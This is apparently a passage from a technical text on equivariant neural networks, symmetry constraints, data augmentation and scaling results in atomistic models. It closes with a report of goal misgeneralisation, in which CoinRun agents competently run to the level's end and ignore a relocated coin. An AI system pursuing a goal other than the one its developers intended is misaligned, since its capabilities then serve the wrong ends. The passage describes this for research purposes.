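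Averaging over a group requires running the network once for each group element. A continuous group, such as the group of rotations, has infinitely many elements, so developers average over a finite grid of them, which reduces the symmetry violation but may not remove it.

### Moving each input to a standard pose

The earlier method of moving each input to one representative of its orbit is cheaper, because it runs the network only once. For an equivariant output, it must also undo the move afterwards. If c(x) is the transformation that brings x to its representative, or standard pose, and h is an ordinary network, the system computes

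f(x) = c(x)⁻¹h(c(x)x).

For a photograph, the rule might be to turn the brightest quarter to the top left. All four rotations then give h the same picture, so equivariance is exact. But a tiny change in the input can change the pose. If two quarters are almost equally bright, one extra bright pixel may change which is brightest and turn the picture by 90 degrees, and h may give quite different outputs for the two poses. Frame averaging reduces this sensitivity by averaging over a few candidate poses instead of choosing one.

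### Data augmentation and penalties

Data augmentation is easy to adapt to a new symmetry because it changes only the training pairs, from (x, y) to (gx, gy). But a single network trained this way may not be exactly equivariant, as Moskalev and colleagues found with digits.

Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth (2023), in *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks*, compare training on augmented data with training a network whose weights are constrained to respect the symmetry. Under certain conditions on the architecture and the augmentation, both methods have the same symmetric stationary points, meaning symmetric weight settings where the slope of the loss is zero. But such a point can be stable for the constrained network and unstable for the augmented one. As a simple illustration, suppose the loss is s² − a² + a⁴, where s is a symmetric weight and a measures asymmetry.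 The constrained network has a = 0 and settles at s = 0. The slope there is also zero for the augmented network, but the slightest asymmetry grows until a is about 0.71 or −0.71.

The number of copies needed depends on the symmetry. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimate it for networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. They assume that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström (one ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ metres). An atom 4 ångströms from the centre moves over a sphere of area 4π × 4² as the structure rotates, so covering the sphere takes about 4π × 4² / 0.1² ≈ 20,000 copies. Mirror symmetry needs only two. Shifting a crystal within a cell 10 ångströms wide needs about a million, and even then the learned invariance would not carry over to coordinates outside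 the training range. Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms needs 30!, or about 3 × 10³². Modern atomistic networks therefore almost always build in translations and reorderings. Even models called "unconstrained" usually leave only rotations, and sometimes energy conservation, to training.

A symmetry penalty, like the one Moskalev and colleagues tried, adds the violation itself to the loss:

task loss + λ⟨‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖²⟩,

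where the angle brackets denote an average over transformations and λ sets the strength. The penalty does not involve the correct outputs, so developers can also compute it on unlabelled inputs. However, if the target is invariant, a function that gives the same answer to everything has a penalty of zero. A low penalty is therefore no evidence of accuracy, and a low penalty on training inputs does not guarantee a low one elsewhere.

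### Forces from a single energy

Energy conservation calls for a different construction. Let x list the coordinates of all the atoms, v their velocities and E(x) the energy that a network predicts. The network could output the forces directly, but it can also compute them as the downhill slope of the energy:

F(x) = −∇E(x).

The forces then change the kinetic energy at the rate F·v, while E changes at the rate ∇E·v. These rates always add to zero, so the total energy stays constant. This holds for any smooth E, even a badly wrong one, because the conserved total contains the predicted energy, not the true one. A simulation that moves in finite time steps still adds a small error. If E is invariant under rotation, the forces are automatically equivariant.

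Equivariance alone does not guarantee that energy is conserved. The force F(x, y) = (−y, x) rotates with the particle's position, but it always pushes anticlockwise, so each anticlockwise trip round the unit circle adds 2π to the particle's kinetic energy. No potential energy function can produce this force, because its value would have to fall by 2π over each trip and yet be the same at the start and end.

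Computing forces from the slope of the energy takes an extra pass through the network, and Bigi and colleagues find that predicting forces directly is two to three times as fast. They know of no simple way to teach energy conservation by data augmentation, so they train on direct forces first and then switch to forces from the energy. The second stage is worthwhile because models with direct forces often did worse in applications, even when their test errors were as good or better. In predictions of the shear modulus, a measure of a material's stiffness, the average error was 23.0 gigapascals with direct forces and 8.7 with forces from the energy.

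### What the theory proves

In the quarter-turn example, averaging lowered the mean squared error by 0.0425, which equals the mean squared distance of the four turned-back predictions from their average. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) build their theory in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* on the general version of this equality. Any function f is the sum of an equivariant part Qf and a remainder f − Qf. If the target is equivariant, removing the remainder lowers the expected squared error by the average of ‖f − Qf‖².

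To see why, we can turn the predictions and correct outputs for one orbit back to a common orientation, so that the correct outputs coincide at one point. The mean squared distance from the predictions to that point is the predictions' spread around their average plus the squared distance from that average to the point. Averaging removes the spread and leaves the second term.

The argument gives every orientation equal weight, so Elesedy and Zaidi assume that the group leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. If nearly all the pictures are upright, averaging can raise the error, as it did for the upright picture above. For symmetric inputs, they calculate the gain for linear least-squares models and give the first proof that it is greater than zero. Earlier work had only found smaller upper bounds on the error of symmetric models. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance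 in Kernel Methods* (Elesedy, 2021) extends the result to a form of kernel regression. These theorems concern familiar inputs, because under a symmetric distribution a rotated picture is no rarer than an upright one.

Wang, Walters and Yu (2022), in *Data Augmentation vs. Equivariant Networks*, compare the two methods for forecasting a system whose behaviour changes over time. They derive an upper limit on each method's forecasting error, which is lower for equivariant networks. One reason is that equivariant functions form a smaller set, so fewer wrong functions can fit the data by chance. Another is that the limit for augmentation has an extra term, which measures how far the training data depart from symmetry and is zero if the symmetry is exact. Wang and colleagues point out that the limits can be arbitrarily loose, so the method with the lower limit may still have the larger error. Both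 limits contain the same term for the change between the training period and the next time step, so the theory does not show that equivariant networks handle that change better.

### Does the advantage last at scale?

Many researchers expect built-in symmetry to matter less as data and computing power grow, because a large enough network can learn the symmetry. AlphaFold 3, a prominent model of protein structure, uses a non-equivariant architecture. Two studies have tested the idea by training models of many sizes.

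Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. From two moments of a scene, a model had to predict the position of every object at the next. They compared an ordinary transformer with a similar one that respects rotations, translations and reflections, using between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations for training. Both already respected reorderings of the input. With C for the number of operations, the best achievable losses followed

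L = 1.03 / C^0.268 (ordinary) and L = 0.14 / C^0.236 (equivariant).

The equivariant model did better at every budget, with about half the loss. On the fitted curves, its advantage shrinks slightly, from a factor of 2.3 at 10¹⁶ operations to 1.8 at 10¹⁹, but the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so this is not good evidence of a trend.

In another experiment, they fixed the training budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of distinct data. With little data, the ordinary transformer did much worse than the equivariant one, but augmentation closed this gap when training repeated the data thousands of times. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model stayed ahead.

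Brehmer and colleagues say that they cannot settle the question in their title. They studied one task and two families of models, using at most about a millionth of the compute used for the largest language models of the time. They also measured compute by a theoretical count of operations. Two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant one used the hardware less efficiently.

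Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a larger effect. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million examples of molecules, each seen once, to predict energies and forces, and measured the loss on 27,000 held-out examples. The loss L depended on computation C as L = F·C^(−γ), with a different exponent γ for each architecture. The last column of the table, calculated from these exponents, gives the fraction of the loss that remains after a hundredfold increase in computation.

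| Architecture | Geometric features | Exponent γ | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | Raw relative positions | 0.142 | 52% |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 45% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 31% |
| eSEN | Features of higher angular order | 0.403 | 16% |

If these curves continue, an unconstrained network will fall further behind as computation increases. The ranking was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations.

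They also tried adding a symmetry loss to the unconstrained network, using five random rotations of each molecule. This left the exponent practically unchanged and multiplied the computation by six. By their fit, the network's loss is therefore about 29% higher for the same computation. Their symmetry loss compares the prediction for a rotated molecule with the rotated correct answer, so it amounts to augmentation and does not test the penalty on f(gx) − g f(x). Ordinary augmentation did no better at closing the gap. In a test with 1% of the data and 100 passes through it, augmentation prevented overfitting, but eSEN's lead still grew with computation.

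Symmetry cannot fully explain the exponents. EGNN and GemNet-OC both respect rotations, yet the gap between their exponents is larger than the gap between EGNN's and the unconstrained network's. Raising the highest angular order in eSEN from 2 to 4 also improved its exponent, although every version is equivariant. Richer geometric features evidently account for part of the gain. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh add that their models were of academic size, and that they tried only one simple symmetry loss and did not test standard poses, frame averaging or a form of pretraining that unconstrained models often use.

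Both studies tested on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. They are good evidence that building in a symmetry makes learning more efficient on familiar kinds of input, though their results differ on whether the advantage grows. Neither establishes anything about extrapolation, because a model's score on held-out examples doesn't limit how large its errors can be on other kinds of input.

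### Unconstrained models that compete

The evidence on the other side comes from the same field. Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, trained an ordinary transformer with a penalty on its internal representation. If h(m) is the representation of a molecule m, a second network T learns what a rotation g does to it, and the penalty is

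‖h(gm) − T(g, h(m))‖².

T plays much the same role as the matrix in Dinh and Deny's experiment with rotated digits. Elhag and colleagues tested the method, which they call TransIP, on 2.8 million molecules chosen to have chemical compositions outside the training distribution. The molecules' orientations were still within that distribution, because training drew rotations uniformly.

With a million training molecules, a small TransIP model had an average force error of 255 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström), compared with 600 for the same transformer trained with augmentation. With four million, the errors were 147 and 180. The gap was wider for the largest model, with errors of 58 and 485. However, the augmented transformers did worse as they got larger, which suggests that five passes through the data were too few to train them properly.

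After 80 passes, the largest TransIP model had an energy error of 1.60 meV per atom and a force error of 14.7 meV/Å. It was better on energy but worse on forces than a small eSEN model, which had errors of 1.89 and 11.1. Larger equivariant models beat TransIP on both, and the best force error was 6.8 meV/Å. TransIP was faster than the small eSEN, processing about 25,000 atoms per second compared with 15,000.

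Bigi and colleagues make a stronger case with PET, a network that learns rotations by augmentation. On a standard benchmark for discovering stable crystals, a PET model with 730 million parameters had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false discoveries) of 0.924, against 0.925 for eSEN, and predicted heat conduction better. On a collection of small organic molecules, PET had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five. PET trained for three times as many passes, but each pass took less computation, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total was similar. PET also balanced speed and accuracy very well. These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that unconstrained networks fall behind, though Bigi and colleagues compared finished models and did not measure scaling exponents.

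The benchmark scores for crystals include averaging over a grid of rotations, so the symmetry was not entirely learned. Without averaging, the error in the predicted crystal structures rose from 0.060 to 0.070. The remaining symmetry error matters most where symmetry requires a force to be exactly zero, as at the origin in the earlier example of a force in the plane. In one form of titanium, the atoms are arranged so symmetrically that an equivariant model predicts no force on any of them. This arrangement is unstable, and PET's small symmetry error was enough to make the simulated crystal deform into a different structure.

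Bigi and colleagues then relaxed 256,963 crystals to a nearby energy minimum. With forces derived from the energy, 70% kept their original symmetry to within 0.01 ångström and 88% to within 0.1 ångström. With forces predicted directly, only 16% kept it to within 0.01 ångström, but averaging the predictions over rotations raised that to 77%.

Abbott and colleagues extended PET to properties such as electron density and the response of molecules to magnetic fields. Larger models had smaller symmetry errors, and averaging N separately trained networks divided the symmetry error by roughly √N. For electron density, the largest version of PET took about a third as much computing time per atom as NequIP-L, an equivariant model, and could fit 14 times as many atoms on one processor. But in the components of highest angular order, the symmetry error was still at least half as large as the error left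 after averaging over rotations.

### Unfamiliar molecules

A few of these tests used inputs clearly unlike the training data, and neither approach has a consistent advantage on them. Bigi and colleagues trained a PET model on inorganic crystals and tested it on other kinds of matter. They compared it with GRACE, an equivariant network trained on the same collections of crystals. On molecules, PET scored 0.85 and GRACE 0.75, where 1 is best. On reactions at catalyst surfaces, PET's average error in the reaction energy was 4.2 electronvolts and GRACE's was 0.7. Outliers probably explain much of that difference, since the two models got similar shares of the energy barriers nearly right. The reference calculations varied between datasets, so the scores are only a rough guide.

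In the electron-density tests, NequIP-L was more accurate than PET on a set of molecules outside the training distribution when both were trained on the same reference densities. PET overtook NequIP-L after training on better-calculated references. No one has trained NequIP-L on those references, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to PET rather than the references.

Abbott and colleagues also looked at where PET fails. It predicted the infrared and Raman spectra of most of about 7,200 molecules very well, and its few bad predictions were mostly for chemistry that was rare in training, such as a family of phosphorus compounds with a single training example. These predictions also changed with the molecule's orientation, over ten times as much as the good ones did. But the broken symmetry wasn't the main problem, since averaging each poor prediction over 24 orientations clearly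 improved only one molecule. For another, the match with the reference spectrum ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on orientation, and the averaged spectrum was no closer to the reference. Averaging repaired the learning premise, but the connection premise still failed because the model had seen too few similar molecules to be reliably right in any orientation.

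## When the symmetry is false or the data are lopsided

Weight sharing, group averaging and data augmentation can impose a false symmetry as easily as a true one. A classifier with a false symmetry built in satisfies the learning premise exactly but still gives wrong answers, because the truth premise fails. How much this reduces accuracy depends on which transformed inputs occur and what their correct outputs are.

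### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) gives an example task in which every input is a point on a ring. Points on the right half are orange and those on the left half are blue.

- A classifier that ignores reflection across the horizontal axis has *correct* equivariance, because each point's mirror image also lies on the ring and has the same colour.
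- A classifier that ignores half-turns has *incorrect* equivariance, because a half-turn takes every orange point to a blue one.
- A classifier that ignores scaling has *extrinsic* equivariance, because doubling a point's distance from the centre takes it off the ring, where no inputs occur.

One task can involve all three kinds of equivariance, so *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applies the definitions to each pair of an input and a transformation. In the paper's example, a 180-degree rotation is correct for the digit 0, incorrect for 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for 4, because upside-down 4s do not occur in the data.

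These definitions do not quite match the truth premise, because they compare the model with the target only on inputs that occur. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also assume that test inputs follow the training distribution. If gx lies outside that distribution, the symmetry counts as extrinsic whether or not the target function obeys it there.

### The unavoidable error

An invariant classifier gives every input in an orbit the same label. Suppose inputs whose correct label is A carry 70% of the probability on an orbit, and inputs whose correct label is B carry the other 30%. The classifier does best by answering A, and it is still wrong 30% of the time on that orbit, however large the network or the training set.

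In general, if p(z) is the probability of input z, an orbit O adds at least

k(O) = min over labels y of Σ p(z), summed over the z in O whose correct label is not y,

to the total error. The minimum total error is the sum of k(O) over all orbits, and a flexible enough classifier can reach it. For example, take two orbits of two inputs each. The inputs in one orbit have probabilities 0.4 and 0.3 and different labels, while the inputs in the other share a label. The best invariant classifier gives up the input with probability 0.3, so its error is 30%.

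For numerical outputs and squared error, the best single answer on an orbit is the average of the correct outputs, and the unavoidable error is their variance. An equivariant model has a similar minimum error, calculated after turning the correct outputs back to a common orientation.

Wang, Park and colleagues tested the limit with pictures of three coloured ducks. Each example was a pair of pictures, and every duck turned by the same multiple of 45° from the first picture to the second. The network had to identify the angle. When the ducks are seen from directly above, rotating both pictures together doesn't change the answer, so invariance is correct. They then made invariance incorrect by reversing the sign of the answer whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one in the first picture. Rotating the scene can change which duck is on the left, so one orbit now contains answers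 of both signs.

Reversing the sign makes no difference to turns of 0° and 180°, which are two of the eight possible answers. For the other six, half of each orbit has one label and half has the other. The highest possible accuracy for the invariant network is therefore

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%.

The invariant network's results matched this ceiling, and an ordinary convolutional network did better. Training the ordinary network on rotated copies made it worse.

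A false symmetry can still be better than none when data are scarce. Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, show this for a linear map with d inputs and d outputs. The target differs by an amount ε from a map that respects cyclic shifts, and the examples have noise of standard deviation σ. A model that respects shifts has d weights and an unconstrained one has d². With n examples, each weight adds about σ²/n to the error, so the errors are roughly

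ε² + σ²d/n (shifts imposed) and σ²d²/n (unconstrained).

They are equal at n = σ²d(d − 1)/ε². For d = 12, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this gives 3,300 examples; the median crossing point in simulations was about 3,360. With fewer examples, the model with the slightly false symmetry was more accurate. Imposing only part of the symmetry was never best when the asymmetry had no particular pattern. But when the target nearly obeyed a smaller group of shifts, imposing just that group was best between about 80 and 2,500 examples.

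In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a false symmetry in one place can cause errors elsewhere, because the value of a state (the reward the system can expect from there on) depends on the values of the states reachable from it. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) describes a grid with a goal and obstacles. Rotating the goal but not the obstacles changed the values most around the obstacles, and the change spread to the surrounding cells. A learner with rotational symmetry built in chose bad moves in the affected region.

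### Extrinsic symmetry can help or hurt

Six other changes to the duck pictures made the symmetry extrinsic. For example, when a camera looks at the ducks from an angle, rotating the picture is not the same as rotating the ducks, and it produces a picture the camera would never take. The network with rotation built in still beat the ordinary one under all six changes, especially with few training examples. Adding rotated copies to the ordinary network's training data nearly closed the gap. Rotating the picture was apparently similar enough to rotating the ducks to help the networks learn.

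Enforcing an extrinsic symmetry can also remove the feature that most easily separates the classes. For example, if (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) belong to one class and (0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, −1) to the other, the sign of the third coordinate separates them. A linear classifier that must ignore this sign can use only the first two coordinates. No straight line separates (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the classifier can get at most three of the four points right. The unavoidable error is still zero, because none of the mirrored points occurs in the data and so no orbit has mixed labels. A more flexible invariant classifier could get all four right, but it would have to learn a harder rule.

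Wang, Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect with a simulated robot that had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. Each side of the workspace had its own five shades of grey, so a mirrored scene, with the shades on the wrong sides, never occurred. An ordinary network succeeded in 99.5% of tests. A network that had to mirror its action whenever the scene was mirrored could tell left from right only by learning the shades, and it succeeded in 71.5%. Nobody yet has a general theory of when extrinsic symmetry helps.

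### The digits 6 and 9

A symmetry can be true of the target even when the data favour some members of an orbit over others. *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* (Wang, Hofgard and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes functional symmetry breaking, where the target violates the symmetry, f\*(gx) ≠ g f\*(x), from distributional symmetry breaking, where the input probabilities do, p(gx) ≠ p(x). Coffee mugs that mostly appear with the handle at the side give lopsided data, but the symmetry is true because a mug is still a mug in any pose. The reverse also happens in a collection with equal numbers of left and right hands, where mirror images may be equally common but mirroring a hand changes its label.

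It is harder to say whether the digits 6 and 9 are a case of false symmetry or of lopsided data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues call the half-turn incorrect because it turns a 6 into a 9. Lawrence and colleagues treat the same case as lopsided data. In their view, a half-turned 6 is still a 6, even though it looks like a 9, and people rarely write it that way up.

Experiments with a network that ignores quarter-turns and reflections suggest that the half-turn is a false symmetry for some digits, while for others the data are lopsided. If a half-turned printed 6 were identical to a 9, such a network could get only half of the 6s and 9s right. These make up a fifth of the data, so its error would be at least 10%. The measured error was 7.5%, with 63% of 6s and 76% of 9s correct, probably because the two shapes differ slightly in some fonts. On handwritten digits, the same kind of network got 94%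 of 6s and 95% of 9s right, compared with 98% and 97% for an ordinary network. Handwritten 6s and 9s therefore usually differ in shape as well as orientation, so lopsided data is the better description for them. In a font where the shapes are identical, the half-turn is a false symmetry, because a half-turned 6 and a 9 are the same picture, and no function of the picture alone can label it both 6 and 9.

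Reflections did more damage than rotations. Accuracy on handwritten 2s fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, because a flipped 2 can look like a 5.

### A test for lopsided data

Lawrence and colleagues measure lopsidedness by training a classifier to recognise transformed data. They leave half of the examples as they are, apply a random transformation to each of the others, and train a small network to predict which half an example came from. The test needs no labels. If every member of an orbit is equally common, the two halves look alike and accuracy on held-out examples stays near 50%. Accuracy rises as the distribution of poses becomes more uneven.

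Suppose that an orbit has r poses and that the original data use m of them equally often. The classifier's best strategy is to answer "original" for those m poses and "transformed" for the rest. It is wrong only when a transformed example happens to land in one of the m poses. Half of the examples are transformed and a fraction m/r of those land there, so the best possible accuracy is

1 − m/(2r).

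For one pose out of eight, this is 1 − 1/16, or about 94%. For digits under quarter-turns, it is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%, and the trained classifier came within a percentage point of that.

Many standard scientific datasets are extremely lopsided. The test scored 98% on QM9, a collection of 133,000 small molecules, probably because the software that generated their shapes aligns them by default. It scored 99% on OC20, which contains molecules on catalyst surfaces, because the surfaces all lie in the same plane. In a collection of molecular simulations, it scored 98% for aspirin but 80% for ethanol. The test also distinguished the original order of atoms from a shuffled one 95% of the time in crystals written as text for a language model. Other researchers had already found that shuffling the atoms in training made the model generate worse crystals, although the order has no physical meaning.

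### Whether the test inputs are lopsided too

The next table compares networks trained with and without randomly rotated copies of the data. QM7b is another collection of small molecules, and ModelNet40 contains computer models of 40 types of object. For the molecules, the networks predicted the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly electric charge is distributed. The errors are in thousandths of an atomic unit for QM7b and thousandths of a debye for QM9.

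| Dataset | Lopsidedness test | Measure | Original test inputs, no augmentation | Original test inputs, augmentation | Rotated test inputs, no augmentation | Rotated test inputs, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87% | accuracy | 98.8% | 97.6% | 40.7% | 97.6% |
| ModelNet40 | 94% | accuracy | 78.1% | 62.0% | 16.9% | 62.4% |
| QM7b | 90% | error | 100 | 52 | 161 | 53 |
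| QM9 | 98% | error | 275 | 245 | 471 | 243 |

On ModelNet40, augmentation lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points if the test objects are aligned like the training objects, and raises it by 45 if they are not. A developer who checked only the usual held-out score would drop the augmentation, and the system would then fail on rotated objects. Which choice is better depends on the inputs the system will receive in use, and the training data do not contain that information.

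The result for molecules is more surprising: augmentation improved the dipole predictions even on the original, aligned test inputs. The difference may be partly because orientation predicts the answer better in ModelNet40. When Lawrence and colleagues tried to predict each object's type from its computed orientation alone, accuracy was 12.5%, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. In QM9, knowing the orientation reduced the error by only a few per cent. When they aligned the QM7b molecules so that every dipole pointed along the same axis, an unconstrained network did better than an equivariant one.

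This explains why augmentation need not hurt on molecules, but not why it helps. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that small groups of atoms occur in many orientations even when the whole molecules are aligned, so a network can reuse what it learns about each group. The lopsidedness score for these small groups in QM9 was only 66%, which fits this explanation, but they have not shown that this reuse causes the improvement.

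### When a true invariance hurts

Averaging a learned function over a true symmetry can increase its error. Suppose the target is y = x₁, which doesn't change when a reflection flips the sign of x₂, and suppose x₂ always equals x₁ in the training data. A linear learner that minimises the sum of squared weights will fit these data perfectly with ½x₁ + ½x₂. Averaging this function over the reflection removes the x₂ term and leaves ½x₁, which no longer fits the data.

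| Input | Correct output | Learned function | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as in training | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1), reflected | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Averaging lowers the mean squared error from 0.5 to 0.25 if both inputs are equally common, but raises it from 0 to 0.25 if only the familiar input occurs.

Augmentation would do better here, because training on both (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives y = x₁. For linear regression with more examples than features, Lawrence and colleagues prove that augmentation always helps, even with lopsided data. With n examples, d features and noise of variance σ², the expected error is σ²d/(n − d − 1). Augmentation replaces d with the number of invariant features, d₀. For n = 101, d = 50 and d₀ = 10, the error falls from σ² to about 0.11σ². But if the model is instead averaged after training, strong correlations between invariant and other features can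 make its error arbitrarily large.

Augmentation can also hurt when there are more features than examples, as in most neural networks. Lawrence and colleagues analyse a model in which a few strong correlations link the invariant features to the others. In the limit of very strong correlations, augmented and ordinary regression are both right on average, but the augmented predictions vary more from one noisy training set to another. Intuitively, a non-invariant feature can provide a second source of information about the invariant one, and augmentation prevents the model from using it.

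Equivariant networks lose the same information. If the loss respects the symmetry, gradient descent gives an equivariant network exactly the same weights whether the training examples are all upright or each rotated at random. The network therefore cannot learn that upright examples are typical.

A compromise is to augment only with transformations that look natural. In a trial with 1,000 handwritten digits, Lawrence and colleagues used the lopsidedness classifier to choose the rotations. The results were close to those of full augmentation or no augmentation, whichever did better, whether the original digits were upright, fully rotated or partly rotated. But this method leaves out unusual poses by design, so it helps little if they appear later.

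### Symmetric inputs with asymmetric outputs

An equivariant network can fail even when the laws behind the data are exactly symmetric. Any transformation that leaves the input unchanged must also leave the output unchanged, which is why the force at the origin had to be zero. The output must therefore have at least as much symmetry as the input.

Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, give the example of a particle with energy U(x) = (x² − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1 and x = −1. Replacing x by −x does not change the energy curve. A network that respects this reflection and receives the curve as input must therefore output a position equal to its own negative, which can only be 0. But 0 is the top of the hump between the two low points, where the slightest push will make the particle roll off.

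When hot, barium titanate forms a cubic crystal with a titanium ion at the centre of each cell. When it cools to about 120 °C, the ion moves off-centre along one of the cube's axes. An equivariant network that receives only the cubic crystal has to predict that the ion stays at the centre, because nothing in the input distinguishes one direction along an axis from the opposite one.

The developer's best response depends on where the asymmetry comes from. In explicit symmetry breaking, something outside the input sets the direction. For example, a strong magnetic field aligns the magnetised regions of a piece of iron. The symmetry is false if the network receives only the iron, but true if it also receives the field, because rotating the iron and the field together rotates the magnetisation. In spontaneous symmetry breaking, there is no external field and each region is equally likely to point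 in any direction, so the set of possible answers is symmetric even though no single answer is.

A network's internal features can lose information for the same reason. *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks that give identical features to differently rotated copies of a symmetric shape. Suppose a layer summarises a square by a single vector in the plane that turns with the square. A quarter-turn leaves the square unchanged, so the vector must be zero. The vector for a square tilted by 20° is also zero, so later layers cannot recover the tilt. The paper shows how to predict this loss from the types of feature in a layer, so developers can choose features that avoid it.

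### Relaxed symmetry and symmetry-breaking inputs

An ordinary group convolution uses the same filter for every orientation. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022) introduced a relaxed version that combines several filters, in proportions that can vary with the orientation. More filters allow larger departures from the symmetry.

Wang, Hofgard and colleagues start with equal weights for every orientation, so the network is exactly equivariant before training. They prove that the weights become unequal only if the training examples have less symmetry than the network. In one test, they trained a network built for quarter-turns to map a square to a target shape. When the target was also a square, the four weights stayed equal. When it was a rectangle, the weights for 0° and 180° stayed equal, as did those for 90° and 270°, but the two pairs differed from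 each other. When the target had no symmetry, all four weights differed. A developer can therefore use the weights to identify which symmetry the data break.

Xie and Smidt point out two limits of this approach. If the particle settles at 1 and −1 equally often, the training data as a whole are symmetric, so training does not separate the weights and the network still outputs 0. Once the weights do separate, the network is no longer guaranteed to satisfy the identity on transformed inputs, so the learning premise becomes uncertain again.

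Relaxation can also be temporary. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) describes a method that adds an unconstrained branch to each equivariant layer and reduces the branch's strength to zero during training. This gives training more freedom, but the finished network is exactly equivariant, so the method cannot correct a false symmetry.

For spontaneous symmetry breaking, Xie and Smidt keep the network exactly equivariant and give it an additional input that picks one of the possible answers. For the particle, this input could be b = 1 or b = −1, chosen at random. A reflection changes the signs of both b and the answer, so the network can return b without violating the symmetry. Running the network once with each value gives both low points. In general, the method has to detect each input's symmetry to determine which additional inputs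 to use.

Giving a network the same extra input with every example can instead remove part of a symmetry. *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* (2026) uses this to make one architecture equivariant to whichever subgroup a task requires. For instance, an arrow that always marks the top of the page would let a rotation-equivariant network distinguish a 6 from a 9.

### Learning which symmetry to impose

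These methods start from a group that somebody has chosen. Santos-Escriche and colleagues designed LieAugmenter to find a continuous symmetry while it trains the prediction network. It generates transformations of the form

g = exp(w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …),

where exp is the matrix exponential, the w's are random numbers and each L is a trainable matrix that describes a small change, such as a slight rotation. The loss includes the error of f(gx) against the transformed correct output. If a transformation conflicts with the data, this error grows and training changes the matrices. Further penalties prevent them from settling on "do nothing" or duplicating one another.

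On digits rotated by every angle, LieAugmenter recovered rotation and reached 99.1% accuracy, the same as augmentation with the known symmetry. In a harder test, the training digits were rotated by at most 90° either way and the test digits by more than that. LieAugmenter's accuracy averaged 90.8% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 6.5. Accuracy was 55.2% without augmentation and 99.1% when augmenting with true rotations. It was 91.6% when augmenting with the symmetries found by LieGAN, an earlier method that looks for transformations that leave the distribution of inputs unchanged.

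On one QM9 property, LieAugmenter's error was 37.1 thousandths of an electronvolt, compared with 36.5 for augmentation with the known symmetry and 52.7 for no augmentation. When Santos-Escriche and colleagues tried data with no continuous symmetry, the learned matrix had one large entry, in a different place on each run, so a developer could spot the problem by repeating the training. The method cannot find reflections, because no series of small changes of this kind turns a shape into its mirror image.

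They prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds only true symmetries. One condition is that small transformations of possible inputs are themselves possible inputs. Extrinsic symmetries do not meet it, and for them the loss gives much weaker evidence. Suppose the training set contains printed 6s but no 9s. A network could learn that a 6 turned upside down is still a 6, make no errors in training, and then label every 9 as a 6.

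## Telling lasting relations from coincidences in the training data

Many relations hold throughout training only by accident, and the training data support them as well as they support the relations that will continue to hold on new inputs. Some of the clearest examples come from video games.

### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, an agent (a system that chooses actions) starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on randomly generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. When they tested the agents with the coin in a random reachable place, the agents still handled the enemies and obstacles competently,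 but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. To distinguish this from a loss of skill, they compare the probability of the agent's path if it were pursuing some goal with the path's probability under a policy with no goal. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old location had a probability above 0.99 of being goal-directed, while an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of 0.07. They consider goal misgeneralisation more dangerous than a loss of skill because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

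The success rate alone can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training on 100,000 levels, and the agent got the moved coin in 59% of test levels. But many of the coins lay on the way to the end, and a baseline agent got the coin in 55.5% of levels. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

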